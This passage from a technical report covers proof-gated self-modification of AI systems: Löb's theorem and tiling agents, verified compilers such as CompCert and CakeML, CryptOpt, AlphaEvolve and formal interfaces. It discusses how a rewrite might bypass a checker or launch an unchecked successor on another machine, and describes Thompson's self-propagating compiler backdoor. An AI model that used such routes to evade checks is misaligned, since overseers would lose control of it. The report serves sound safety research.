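Designers cannot solve this by giving the agent the missing step as an axiom. They can use the same trick of self-reference to write a system whose axioms include "if this system proves φ, then φ", but Löb's theorem makes that system inconsistent, so it would approve any rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show that the problem goes beyond formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed anyway. Because the agent trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is fine. The next version is identical and reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

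If the agent reasons in ZFC instead, it cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from accepting a bad argument, and any way around the obstacle must still prevent this. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest patches lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

### Successors that reason in weaker systems

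A system can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove it. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for each φ. If the current version reasons in T₇ and q reasons in T₆, then step 3 is an axiom of T₇ and the proof of Safe(q) succeeds. By the same argument, q can install a version that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the system reasons in T₀, and no further successor of this kind can pass.

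All the Tₙ are consistent if an inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a standard extra assumption in set theory. Designers could therefore start a system in T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and give it a billion rewrites. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because a system T_ω that contains the axioms for every Tₙ still has to pick a particular n for its first successor, which then has only n rewrites left.

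Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. Each successor also reasons in a weaker system than its predecessor, which is odd for a process meant to increase ability. For software like the pump's, though, the fallback seems more adequate than these objections suggest. A billion rewrites may be more than anyone needs, and proofs about programs seldom need more than ZFC, which every Tₙ includes.

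### Sequences that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for "tiling agents", which could approve similar successors forever, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They proposed reversing the order, so that T₀ has the axioms "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version is inconsistent. All the systems have the same form, so adding 1 to every index in a T₀-proof produces a T₁-proof, and T₀ can prove this. In T₀, "T₀ proves φ" therefore implies "T₁ proves φ", which implies φ, and Löb's theorem applies again.

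They repaired this by making the axioms of Tₙ apply only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Anyone can check this condition for a particular n, but if the systems are based on ordinary arithmetic, they cannot prove it for all n at once, so the argument about adding 1 fails. The sequence is then consistent, but T₀ can derive a contradiction from the claim that the condition holds for every n. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

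Their other construction adds an unknown whole number k to the language. If k is above 0 and the system proves φ, then φ holds with k − 1 in place of k. When a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its predecessor may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. The system is consistent for every value of k, so the guarantee can be extended to any number of steps. But k has no definite value within the system, and it is unclear what an agent would mean by calling an action safe for k steps.

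Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising result, which applies only to statements of the form "for every t, ψ(t)", where a program can decide ψ(t) for any given t. There is an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements, such that Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ of this form. The pump's limit states that the rate is at most 10 at every time step t, so it has this form if a program can compute how the pump and its surroundings behave. In that case, the sequence supplies step 3 for any number of rewrites.

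The result doesn't cover the claim that someone will eventually press a button, because that claim has a different form, "there is a t such that ψ(t)". Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards by rewriting a comparison between two such sums in the required form. For safety invariants, the obstacle can therefore be overcome in principle without false or mysterious axioms, although somebody outside the system still has to accept the whole sequence as sound.

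### Acting on what is assertible

The mathematician Nik Weaver changed the rule for acting instead. His *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) starts with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, where both reason in the same system. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable but cannot infer A from that. It has to go through the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

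Letting the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A is enough in this case. The rule doesn't cover every case, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and it would still be unable to act.

Weaver's general solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer from A that A is assertible. The reverse, "if A is assertible, then A", is not an axiom, because adopting it would mean assuming that all proofs are valid, including those that use it. Weaver also drops the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The machine may then act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A, which resolves both the assistant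 and "either/or" cases.

The safety of this rule depends on a theorem that people prove about the system from outside it. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. If the arithmetic is merely consistent, this guarantee can fail. Weaver gives an example in which the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Self-modification is harder, because the machine must approve in advance every judgment its successor will make. Weaver handles an endless chain of agents by giving the ith agent a number κᵢ, where κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The agent may act if it can prove that the goal is "assertibly assertibly … assertible", with the word repeated κᵢ times. Each agent's standard then appears slightly stricter than its predecessor's, so the predecessor can approve it. The κᵢ cannot be ordinary whole numbers, because those cannot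 keep decreasing forever. Weaver accepts this and thinks that the problem, as usually posed, probably has no standard solution. He also mentions the much simpler option of letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, that could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

Ahrenbach applies the same analysis to logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. If the logic can also express self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The standard logic of belief fails in a similar way. Ahrenbach proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction. He keeps self-reference because people can plainly reason about such sentences, so the natural principle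 to drop is that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Dropping it may be sensible in a model of a person, but it is less useful for a gate that runs on formal proofs, because a system that can check its own proofs satisfies the principle automatically.

### Reflection in a proof assistant

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put some of this into working software in 2015 using HOL4, a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs in higher-order logic and checks every step. They implemented a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The rule doesn't contradict Löb's theorem because it depends on the assumption that a very large infinite set exists, which HOL4's logic cannot prove. Given that assumption, they built a mathematical model of the logic inside the logic itself, and their software automatically proved that φ means the same inside the model as outside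 it.

Such a rule is also useful outside self-improving AI. When a proof is far too long to write out but a short proof shows that it exists, the rule lets the user go directly to the conclusion. Fallenstein and Kumar used an infinite series of ever larger sets to extend the method to systems that replace themselves. This again requires a stronger assumption than the one the successor uses, but here the assumption is explicit in the software.

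### Agents that trust themselves with some probability

An agent might not need to prove that its successor is sound if high confidence were enough. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

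"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a logical inductor, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. By definition, nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against it while risking only a limited amount. It follows that the inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would give the statement about 90% or more now. But this holds only in the limit, after an unspecified amount of computing, and its early probabilities can be almost anything.

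*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. A property tiles, in the paper's sense, if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. If an agent chooses its entire policy at once, the theorem is almost trivial, because it has no later decisions to trust. The main result concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule it will use to make later choices, not the choices themselves. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

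The result depends heavily on those assumptions. One is that a modification can change only a single response to a single observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Another rules out cases where the agent fails to coordinate its own choices. For example, suppose an agent must press a button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red now and get only $5, so it would have a good reason to modify itself.

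Demski and colleagues assume that the agent knows how valuable its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose, an assumption they single out as rather strong. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to be wrong about this value by up to some amount ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. Removing the error would require the agent's estimates to improve with learning, uniformly across all the modifications it might consider.

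Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are a long way from practical advice. The theorems are also about what an agent would want, so even a perfect version would not show that the code implementing the agent is correct.

### Does anyone need to solve this?

In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky argues for using proofs so that self-modification does not add a separate chance of disaster at every step. These chances add up over many rewrites, whereas the risk that a proof system has false axioms is the same after one rewrite as after a million. He concedes that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the paper. He compares the research to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Knowing how to do that would not be enough to build Deep Blue,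 but someone who didn't know how would be confused about chess.

Critics replied that people predict their own future behavior fairly well without proving anything about their soundness, and saw no reason for AI to be different. Defenders answered that such predictions often fail, and that people don't rewrite their brains. Someone who made a billion small changes to an emulation of their own brain would need far more confidence in each change than ordinary judgment provides.

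Another objection was that a system can choose rewrites that are easy to verify, and can require a proof with each. For example, it could divide the world's possible states into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between them, and check them all. Defenders pointed out that the obstacle arises from requiring a proof, so requiring one doesn't avoid it.

Both sides are partly right, because the obstacle appears only when a successor's safety depends on proofs that it will accept in the future. Engineers can prove directly from the code that a new control routine never returns more than 10, without trusting anyone's later proofs. A compiler that translates its own next version avoids the obstacle in the same way.

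### A checker that no rewrite can reach

Even then, a small change to the rule avoids the problem. Suppose a checker for T runs on separate hardware and every rewrite of the pump has to pass it. To install w, someone must prove that w's control routine never returns more than 10 and that w cannot bypass the checker. Both are facts about w's code. The proof doesn't mention later versions, so it doesn't need step 3. People outside the system supply the missing step by induction. If T proves only true statements and the checker has no bugs, then every version keeps the limit. T cannot prove that it proves only true statements, but people would have to believe this anyway to trust any of its proofs.

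The checker doesn't have to stay exactly the same. Call a version w "approved" if

- its control routine never returns more than 10, and
- it installs only programs that T proves to be approved.

The definition refers to itself, but the same construction that produced L makes it legitimate. It fixes only the standard, so the code that applies the standard can improve. For example, a version with a checker 100 times as fast can meet the definition as long as someone proves that the new checker accepts only valid T-proofs. Again, nobody has to prove in T that T is sound.

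The exact wording of the definition matters. Suppose it said that w is approved if it keeps the limit *or* T proves that it is approved. Then T would prove "if T proves that w is approved, then w is approved" directly from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T would prove that every program is approved, including the one that returns 50.

In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader proposed a similar design for a whole AI system, in which the methods of thinking and deciding would be fixed and only the store of beliefs would change. The reader admitted that the restrictions that keep such a system from breaking itself might also keep it from becoming very intelligent. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, revives the idea for programming languages in which a running program can inspect and alter itself. Such software has long been hard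 to verify, and Amin argues that engineers could prove properties of it if every modification had to carry a proof. Progress in verification and in language models has made this more practical.

A fixed standard has drawbacks. The system can't reason its way to a radically different design that falls outside the standard. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an AI system spreading itself over many computers, with no single part playing the role of the original agent. The checker also controls only what runs on the pump. If the software could write a program and start it on another machine, that successor would run unchecked, so the system's other outputs need limits too.

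Freezing T is probably a minor limitation, since mathematicians have used essentially the same axioms for about a century. Freezing the specification is more serious. If a limit of 10 liters turns out to be wrong, the system cannot correct it, even if it has good reasons to, and someone with access to the checker has to make the change.

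## Verified compilers and the search for better code under proof

A compiler's specification is much safer to freeze than the pump's, because a translated program should always do what the original does, however sophisticated the translation becomes. Since compilers also help build their own successors, they are the closest existing example of software that improves itself under proof.

### What a correct compiler guarantees

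Compilers are large and complicated, and most contain errors that can make them silently mistranslate a program. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, has a machine-checked proof that its main part never does this.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), writes S ⇓ B when program S can run with observable behavior B. A behavior records every input and output, and whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading past the end of an array. Let C be the compiled code. One could require S and C to have exactly the same behaviors, but this is too strict. The C language often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, so the source may allow several behaviors and the compiled code only one. And if a program divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, so the compiled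 code runs normally where the source would have gone wrong. Leroy's requirement allows for both cases:

if S never goes wrong, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

Everything the compiled code does is then something the source code permits. (As with the email server, a compiler with open choices could still use them to leak secrets.)

Write S ≈ C when this requirement holds. The compiler is a function, Comp, that either reports an error or produces code. It is verified if there is a formal proof that

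for every S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C.

A compiler that reported an error for every program would be verified in this sense, just as a gate that rejects everything is sound. Ordinary testing can check whether the compiler succeeds on useful programs, which this kind of verification does not establish.

This theorem covers every property of a program's observable behavior. If someone proves that S never goes wrong and that all its behaviors meet some condition, then all the behaviors of C meet it too. The compiler does not need a new proof for each program or condition.

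The relation ≈ is also transitive, which makes the proof manageable. If one stage of the compiler turns S into I, the next turns I into C, and both stages are correct, then S ≈ I and I ≈ C, so S ≈ C. The 2009 version of CompCert had 14 such stages, with eight intermediate languages between the C language and PowerPC instructions.

For some stages, Leroy's team used unproven code to perform the transformation and then ran a validator, a program that compares the result with the original and accepts or rejects it. If the validator is proven to accept only correct translations, the two programs together count as a verified compiler. Such a validator is what this report calls a sound gate, and it is worth using when checking a transformation is simpler than performing it.

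There is good evidence that CompCert's proof works in practice. In 2011, Yang and colleagues systematically tested several compilers. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found flaws in every compiler except the verified part of CompCert. The restriction to the verified part matters because, in 2009, the parser that reads the C code had no proof, and neither did the assembler and linker that produce the final executable.

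CompCert cannot compile itself because it translates C, and its developers wrote most of it in the language of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Another compiler has to turn CompCert into an executable, and CompCert's theorem does not cover that compiler. This gap is getting smaller. *Misquoted No More* (2026) lists two partially verified compilers, CertiCoq and ConCert, that translate Rocq programs into other languages, including C. In principle, engineers could translate CompCert into C this way and then compile the result with CompCert, though the first step would be only partly verified.

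### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose a compiler's source code, K, is written in the language that the compiler translates. Suppose also that someone has proved K correct, meaning that whenever it reads a program S and outputs code C, S ≈ C. Let e₀ be an executable compiler known to be correct.

1. Run e₀ on K to produce a new executable, e₁.
2. Since e₀ is correct, K ≈ e₁.
3. K's correctness is a condition on its observable behavior, so e₁ meets it too. Therefore e₁ is also a correct compiler.

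The same argument applies with e₁ in place of e₀, so by induction every later generation is correct. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the proof of K doesn't rely on proofs that later versions accept.

By itself, this loop soon stops improving anything. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, e₁ and e₂ both apply K's method to the same text, so e₂ and e₃ are byte-for-byte identical. The induction still works, but each further improvement requires someone to write a better K and prove it correct.

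The argument also needs a first correct executable. Even a compiler with a perfect proof has to become binary code somehow, as *Computational Logic* (2017) points out. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML* (2014), solved this problem for a language of the same name, a large subset of the programming language Standard ML. They first defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, the proof assistant that Fallenstein and Kumar also used, and proved it correct. Then they obtained the executable in three steps:

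1. A tool translated the function into CakeML source code and proved that the code computes the function.
2. HOL4 worked out the result of applying the compiler function to that code. Because HOL4 does this by logical inference, the outcome was a theorem stating that this source code compiles to this particular list of simple instructions, called bytecode.
3. A verified translation turned the bytecode into machine code for x86-64 processors, the type in most PCs.

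HOL4 therefore served as e₀, and no earlier compiler was used in the translation. The researchers built the remaining pieces, such as the memory manager, by another method that also produces proofs. The final theorem establishes that the machine code itself, given any program, either prints what the definition of CakeML allows, runs forever because the program does, or stops with an out-of-memory message.

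This first version was slow. On one small benchmark, it was 2.2 times as fast as the slower, interpreted mode of OCaml, a related language, but on the other three it was only about half as fast. Compiled OCaml was faster than it on all four. Kumar and colleagues cared more about reducing what people have to trust than about speed.

Later versions are much more practical. By 2019, the compiler had 12 intermediate languages, many standard optimizations and five target processor types. Tan and colleagues warn that verifying a compiler not designed for verification would take a prohibitive amount of work, so they chose the intermediate languages partly to make the proofs easier. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a new language for low-level software that reuses the later stages of the CakeML compiler and many of their proofs, and can target six processor types. Myreen (2021)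 explains in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that, for some programs, CakeML's proofs extend to the hardware that runs the machine code. The CakeML website offers recent self-compiled versions for download.

### Thompson's hidden password

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could carry a secret from one generation to the next. An attacker changes the compiler's source code to something like this:

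```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a secret password to it
    if source is this compiler:
        add these two rules to it
    return translate(source)
```

The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and then deletes both rules from the source code. The installed executable still contains them. When someone uses it to compile the clean source code, it adds the rules to the new compiler, so they survive every update. The login program accepts the secret password, but the only evidence is in the machine code, not in the source code of the login program or the compiler.

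CakeML's theorem excludes this attack on the compiler. A compiler executable that added a password to the login program would make that program behave differently from its source code. The theorem shows that CakeML's executable never does this, so nobody has to search its machine code for hidden rules. CompCert's theorem gives less protection because it covers the translation method but not CompCert's executable, which another compiler built. If that other compiler had been tampered with, CompCert's executable could contain Thompson's rules.

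The theorem does not protect against a password written openly in the login program's source code, since a correct compiler preserves it. The attack could also move to the proof assistant, HOL4, because an unverified compiler produced its executable. If that compiler had hidden rules, HOL4 might report a theorem that it had not proved. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that they rely on no other compiler, "except perhaps" inside the proof checker. They reduce this risk by relying on a core of about 1,000 lines in HOL4, and people can also recheck the proofs with a separate tool.

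*Metamath Zero* (2019) reported that CakeML could not yet compile HOL4, a step that might remove the last gap, because CakeML lacked features that HOL4 needs. A simpler proof assistant, Candle, did run on CakeML but could not handle many of the techniques in CakeML's own proof. Even if CakeML could compile HOL4, some doubt would remain. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone could exploit a bug in a proof assistant to prove that the assistant has no bugs. The paper recommends making the trusted part small enough for people to inspect.

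### Random mutation with a proof at the end

A verified compiler is useful for self-improvement only if it can find better code. The best search methods rely on a lot of trial and error, which is hard to prove anything about. In one example from cryptography, nobody had to prove anything about the search.

When a web browser sets up a secure connection, it does arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime, such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Each remainder takes up several of the processor's 64-bit registers, so multiplying two remainders takes well over 100 instructions. Programmers used to write many of these routines by hand. Fiat Cryptography, which Erbsen and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates them automatically. It starts from general programs that have correctness proofs, specializes them to a particular prime, and produces simple code with a proof that it computes the right function.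 All major web browsers now use some of this code.

Fiat Cryptography could output C, for example, but an ordinary compiler then had to translate the C into machine instructions. That step had no proof, and the result was slower than the best handwritten code. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt* (2023), replaced the ordinary compiler with a random search:

1. Generate a random translation of the routine into x86-64 instructions.
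2. Make one random change, such as moving an operation to a different place or using a different instruction for it.
3. Time the old and new versions on the actual processor, and keep the new one unless it is slower.
4. Repeat, up to a total of 200,000 changes.

(To avoid getting stuck with a bad start, the program makes 1,000 changes to each of 20 starting points and continues only with the best.)

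In one of the paper's examples, two small changes reduce a routine that computes Z² + (Y + Z)·X + Z from 17 instructions to 11. The first moves an addition directly after the addition whose carry it needs, so the program no longer has to store the carry and retrieve it later. The second replaces an instruction that needs another instruction to clear the carry first.

Timing the code on a real processor also lets the search exploit undocumented features of the chip. Speed needs no proof, since a wrong timing would only lead to slower code.

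To make sure the final version still computes the right function, Kuepper and colleagues wrote an equivalence checker. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in terms of the inputs, and then rewrites the formulas in a standard form. For example, if one program computes (a + b) + c and the other (c + a) + b, the checker turns both into the same sorted sum of a, b and c. If the formulas match for every output, the programs agree on every input.

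A Coq proof shows that the checker accepts only equivalent programs. Combined with Fiat Cryptography's proof, it covers every step from the mathematical definition to the machine instructions. It also guarantees that the code changes no memory other than its own. The theorem doesn't depend on the search, so errors in the search program don't affect the guarantee.

The checker runs only once, on the final version. Earlier versions don't need a proof because nobody uses them for cryptography. If the search introduced an error and never corrected it, the checker would reject the final version, and the only loss would be computing time. In the pump, however, every version controls the flow and selects what to install next, so each rewrite needs a proof before it takes effect. A search needs far fewer proofs when people can run it in isolation and use only its final result.

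Checking was also fast, taking between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes per routine, whereas searching for and verifying all 18 routines took 20 to 40 hours on each machine.

No checker can recognize every pair of equivalent programs, and this one rejects any program that contains a jump. These limits rarely cause trouble because the researchers designed the search and the checker together. The search makes only kinds of changes that the checker can verify, so they expected every final version to pass.

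### How much faster the code became

Kuepper and colleagues compared CryptOpt with GCC and Clang, the two most widely used C compilers, on ten Intel and AMD processors. On average, CryptOpt's code was 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The results for multiplication varied widely between the number systems that different cryptographic standards use:

| Standard | Speed relative to Clang | Speed relative to GCC |
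|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 (used by Bitcoin) | 1.80 | 2.62 |
| P-256 | 1.70 | 2.61 |
| Curve25519 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Curve448 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| P-521 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

CryptOpt was slightly slower than GCC on the last two routines. Both have more than 500 instructions, and the researchers suspect that one small change to such a long program affects its running time too little to guide the search.

The gains over human experts were much smaller. In a complete calculation for Bitcoin's standard, CryptOpt's code needed about 4% fewer processor cycles than the handwritten version. For Curve25519, CryptOpt's code was about 1% faster than one handwritten version in OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library, and about 1% slower than another. It did best on the newest Intel chips, where it beat all the handwritten code, probably because nobody had yet adapted that code to the new design. The main benefit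 is that a machine can match expert work within hours, with a proof, and repeat this for each new chip.

CryptOpt cannot optimize itself, because its own code contains jumps and loops. If a similar system could, the improvement would probably fade quickly. Kuepper and colleagues found that progress was roughly logarithmic in the number of changes, so going from 10,000 changes to 100,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose each tenfold increase makes the code 10% faster. A search program that became 10% faster could try 10% more changes in the same time, which would make the next version only about 0.4% faster. The version after that would gain less than 0.02%. A better search method could restart progress, but someone or something would have to invent it. (Chlipala, who also worked on CryptOpt, has proposed building a self-compiling verified compiler with a large-scale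 search as a research challenge.)

Other researchers have extended the approach to hardware. *CRYPTONITE* (2025) uses automated, verified rewriting of Fiat Cryptography's programs to design specialized circuits that run them.

### Language models as the source of new code

A language model could propose code changes in place of CryptOpt's random ones. It might suggest an entirely different way of doing a calculation, which small random changes would hardly ever find. The guarantee would be just as strong, because it does not depend on where the code came from. However, CryptOpt's checker succeeds so reliably because the search makes only changes that the checker can verify. The checker would probably reject many of a model's best suggestions, even correct ones, unless the model also supplied a proof.

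Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the best-known system for improving code with language models, relies mainly on automatic scoring. A user supplies a starting program and another program that scores candidates. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, the scoring program evaluates them, and promising versions go into a database that the models draw on for further edits.

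Google used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, including software that trains Gemini:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-center machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | The rule only ranks machines that can run the job |
| How a matrix-multiplication routine divides up its work | Routine 23% faster, Gemini training time down 1% | The change leaves the mathematical operation alone |
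| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers confirmed it |
| Compiled code for attention, a central operation in language models | Main part 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | Tests on random inputs, then review by human experts |

The first two checks depend on how engineers set up the problem. Another part of the scheduling software first decides which machines can run a job, and AlphaEvolve's rule only chooses among them. A bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. Melo and colleagues' filter gives the same kind of protection. The guarantee holds only if the surrounding code is correct. In the matrix routine, for example, that code must give correct results however the work is divided.

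AlphaEvolve edited the attention code's instructions directly, so it could have changed the code's output. Random tests ruled out obvious errors during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The paper does not describe a machine-checked proof. Experts can review an occasional important change this way, but they could not review every change in a fast series.

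One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results can be checked completely and automatically. It is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. The check expands the formula for each of the 16 entries in the answer. Each formula can contain any of 256 products of one entry from the first matrix and one from the second, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients to compare with the correct ones. The researchers rounded the numbers in the method to whole or half numbers so that this comparison could be exact. If all the coefficients match, the method works for every pair of matrices, and, as with CryptOpt, nobody has to trust the program that found it.

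AlphaEvolve has since become an ordinary engineering tool. The scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced the system. In 2026 Google made it generally available to cloud customers, as its engineer Tamulevičius announced. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software that computes with encrypted data, and returns only correct programs with top scores to the database. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

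In one sense, AlphaEvolve has already improved itself, since it uses Gemini and helped speed up Gemini's training. Making the matrix routine 1.23 times as fast cut the routine's running time by about 19%, but reduced total training time by only 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Larger savings would require improvements to many other parts of the training process.

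### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

AI software is harder to check than cryptographic code, even when its purpose stays the same. CryptOpt's checker can reorder additions because order does not affect the sum of whole numbers. AI software mostly uses rounded numbers, so changing the order can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Requiring identical answers would rule out many useful speedups, so the specification has to allow small differences.

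Small differences can add up over many rewrites. If each version may differ from the one before by 0.001, the result after a thousand rewrites may differ from the original by 1. Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive, and CompCert's developers relied on transitivity to combine proofs of separate stages. One remedy is to compare every version with the original instead of with its predecessor. Novikov and colleagues did this for the attention code, though they used tests rather than a proof.

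A more basic difference is that a compiler always has a source program to compare its output with. People want a general AI system to gain new abilities, and there may be nothing to compare those with. Suppose a medical system answers "unknown" for a rare disease that its successor can diagnose. A gate that required the same answers would reject the successor, and to accept it, the gate would need a definition of a correct diagnosis that no existing program provides.

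Even verified compilers gain new abilities only when people change the specification. For example, the 2014 version of CakeML could not read or write files, while the 2019 version could communicate with outside software and had new kinds of data, such as arrays that a program can modify. To add these features, the researchers had to define what each one means and extend the proofs to cover it. Pancake shows that such extensions can reuse much of the earlier work, but someone still has to write the new definitions.

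Writing a good specification in advance can be hard, even for a narrow task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only after the experts saw early results. If the specification for a self-improving system develops the same way, freezing it at the start would preserve mistakes that people had not yet noticed.

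Making a program faster can also change its behavior. A chess program that examines positions twice as fast can look further ahead in the same time, so it plays better even though its rules for examining positions have not changed. Faster training software lets a company train a more capable model for the same money. A series of rewrites that only increase speed could therefore contribute to a large increase in ability. The proofs would show that each piece of software still worked correctly, but they would not cover the behavior of the more capable model.

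A safety invariant such as the pump's limit can still apply to a system that learns new behavior, but it covers much less of what people want than a compiler's specification does. Someone who knows a compiler is correct knows nearly everything that matters about its output, apart from speed and leaks.

The compiler approach therefore suits some parts of an AI system much better than others. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude speeds up training code, and the original code defines what the faster version should compute. A proof that the two versions are equivalent, with a suitable allowance for rounding, could in principle replace the correctness checks. The approach suits the trained weights less well because there is no original version that defines what they should compute.

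## The case for mathematically defined interfaces

A compiler is easy to specify because it reads programs and writes programs, and both languages have exact definitions. An AI agent reads emails and web pages, and it acts on bank accounts, machines and people. One way to bring proofs within reach is to give such systems a boundary more like the compiler's. At a mathematically defined interface, every permitted input and output, and the condition an output must meet, has a statement in logic. The argument for building AI systems behind such interfaces has four premises:

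1. A proof about a system needs a formal statement of everything the system receives and emits.
2. Most of what resists formal statement comes from contact with people and nature.
3. Engineers can gather that contact at a small boundary.
4. Everything inside the boundary may then change freely, as long as someone proves the theorem about the boundary again for each new version.

If all four premises hold, a system could keep improving indefinitely without losing the guarantee at its boundary. Each premise is roughly right but has exceptions, and these determine how useful the guarantee is.

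### Any input, but not any output

The demand for a formal statement is too strict about inputs, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody understands. The pump's filter, min(q(request), 10), enforces the limit for every number that could arrive, so its proof does not depend on why someone requests 50 liters. A proof about a mail program can cover every possible string of bytes, including messages from attackers. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* extends this point to poisoned training data. If a system meets its specification whatever its learned component returns, an attacker who corrupts that component's training cannot make the system violate the specification.

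Specifying what a system outputs may not be enough. As with the email server, the timing of an answer can matter as much as its content. An agent that acts also needs a description of what its actions cause. For example, if a booking service can add a fee, a proof that a booking stays within budget has to account for the largest possible fee. Such a description is a small world model, and a model of physical surroundings is much harder to write.

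### What resists formal statement

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes specifications as realistic for pure functions, which return an answer and do nothing else. It predicts that they will fail for human values, and probably for mechanical engineering too.

The weights of a neural network are purely mathematical, yet nobody can say what they should compute. This difficulty usually comes from the task, which is consistent with the premise that people and nature cause most of the trouble in writing specifications. Nobody has a formula for a good medical diagnosis, whereas a network that searches for proofs has an exact standard for its final output. Even in mathematics, people want theorems that are interesting as well as true, and "interesting" has no formula because it depends on mathematicians.

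### Layers that drop out of the theorem

The computer is the best evidence that engineers can confine physical messiness to an interface. The voltage in a wire can take any value in a range, but chip designers make it settle near one of two levels, label these 1 and 0, and build everything else from them. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit, but programmers can mostly ignore the underlying physics. Omohundro describes most engineering disciplines as stacks of models like this, with each layer justified by the one below.

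End-to-end verification turns such a stack into a single theorem. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a lightbulb that people control over the Internet, with one proof for all of its digital parts. Four specifications are involved:

- H, what the hardware circuits do;
- M, what each machine instruction does;
- L, what programs in the source language mean;
- A, which network messages switch the bulb on or off.

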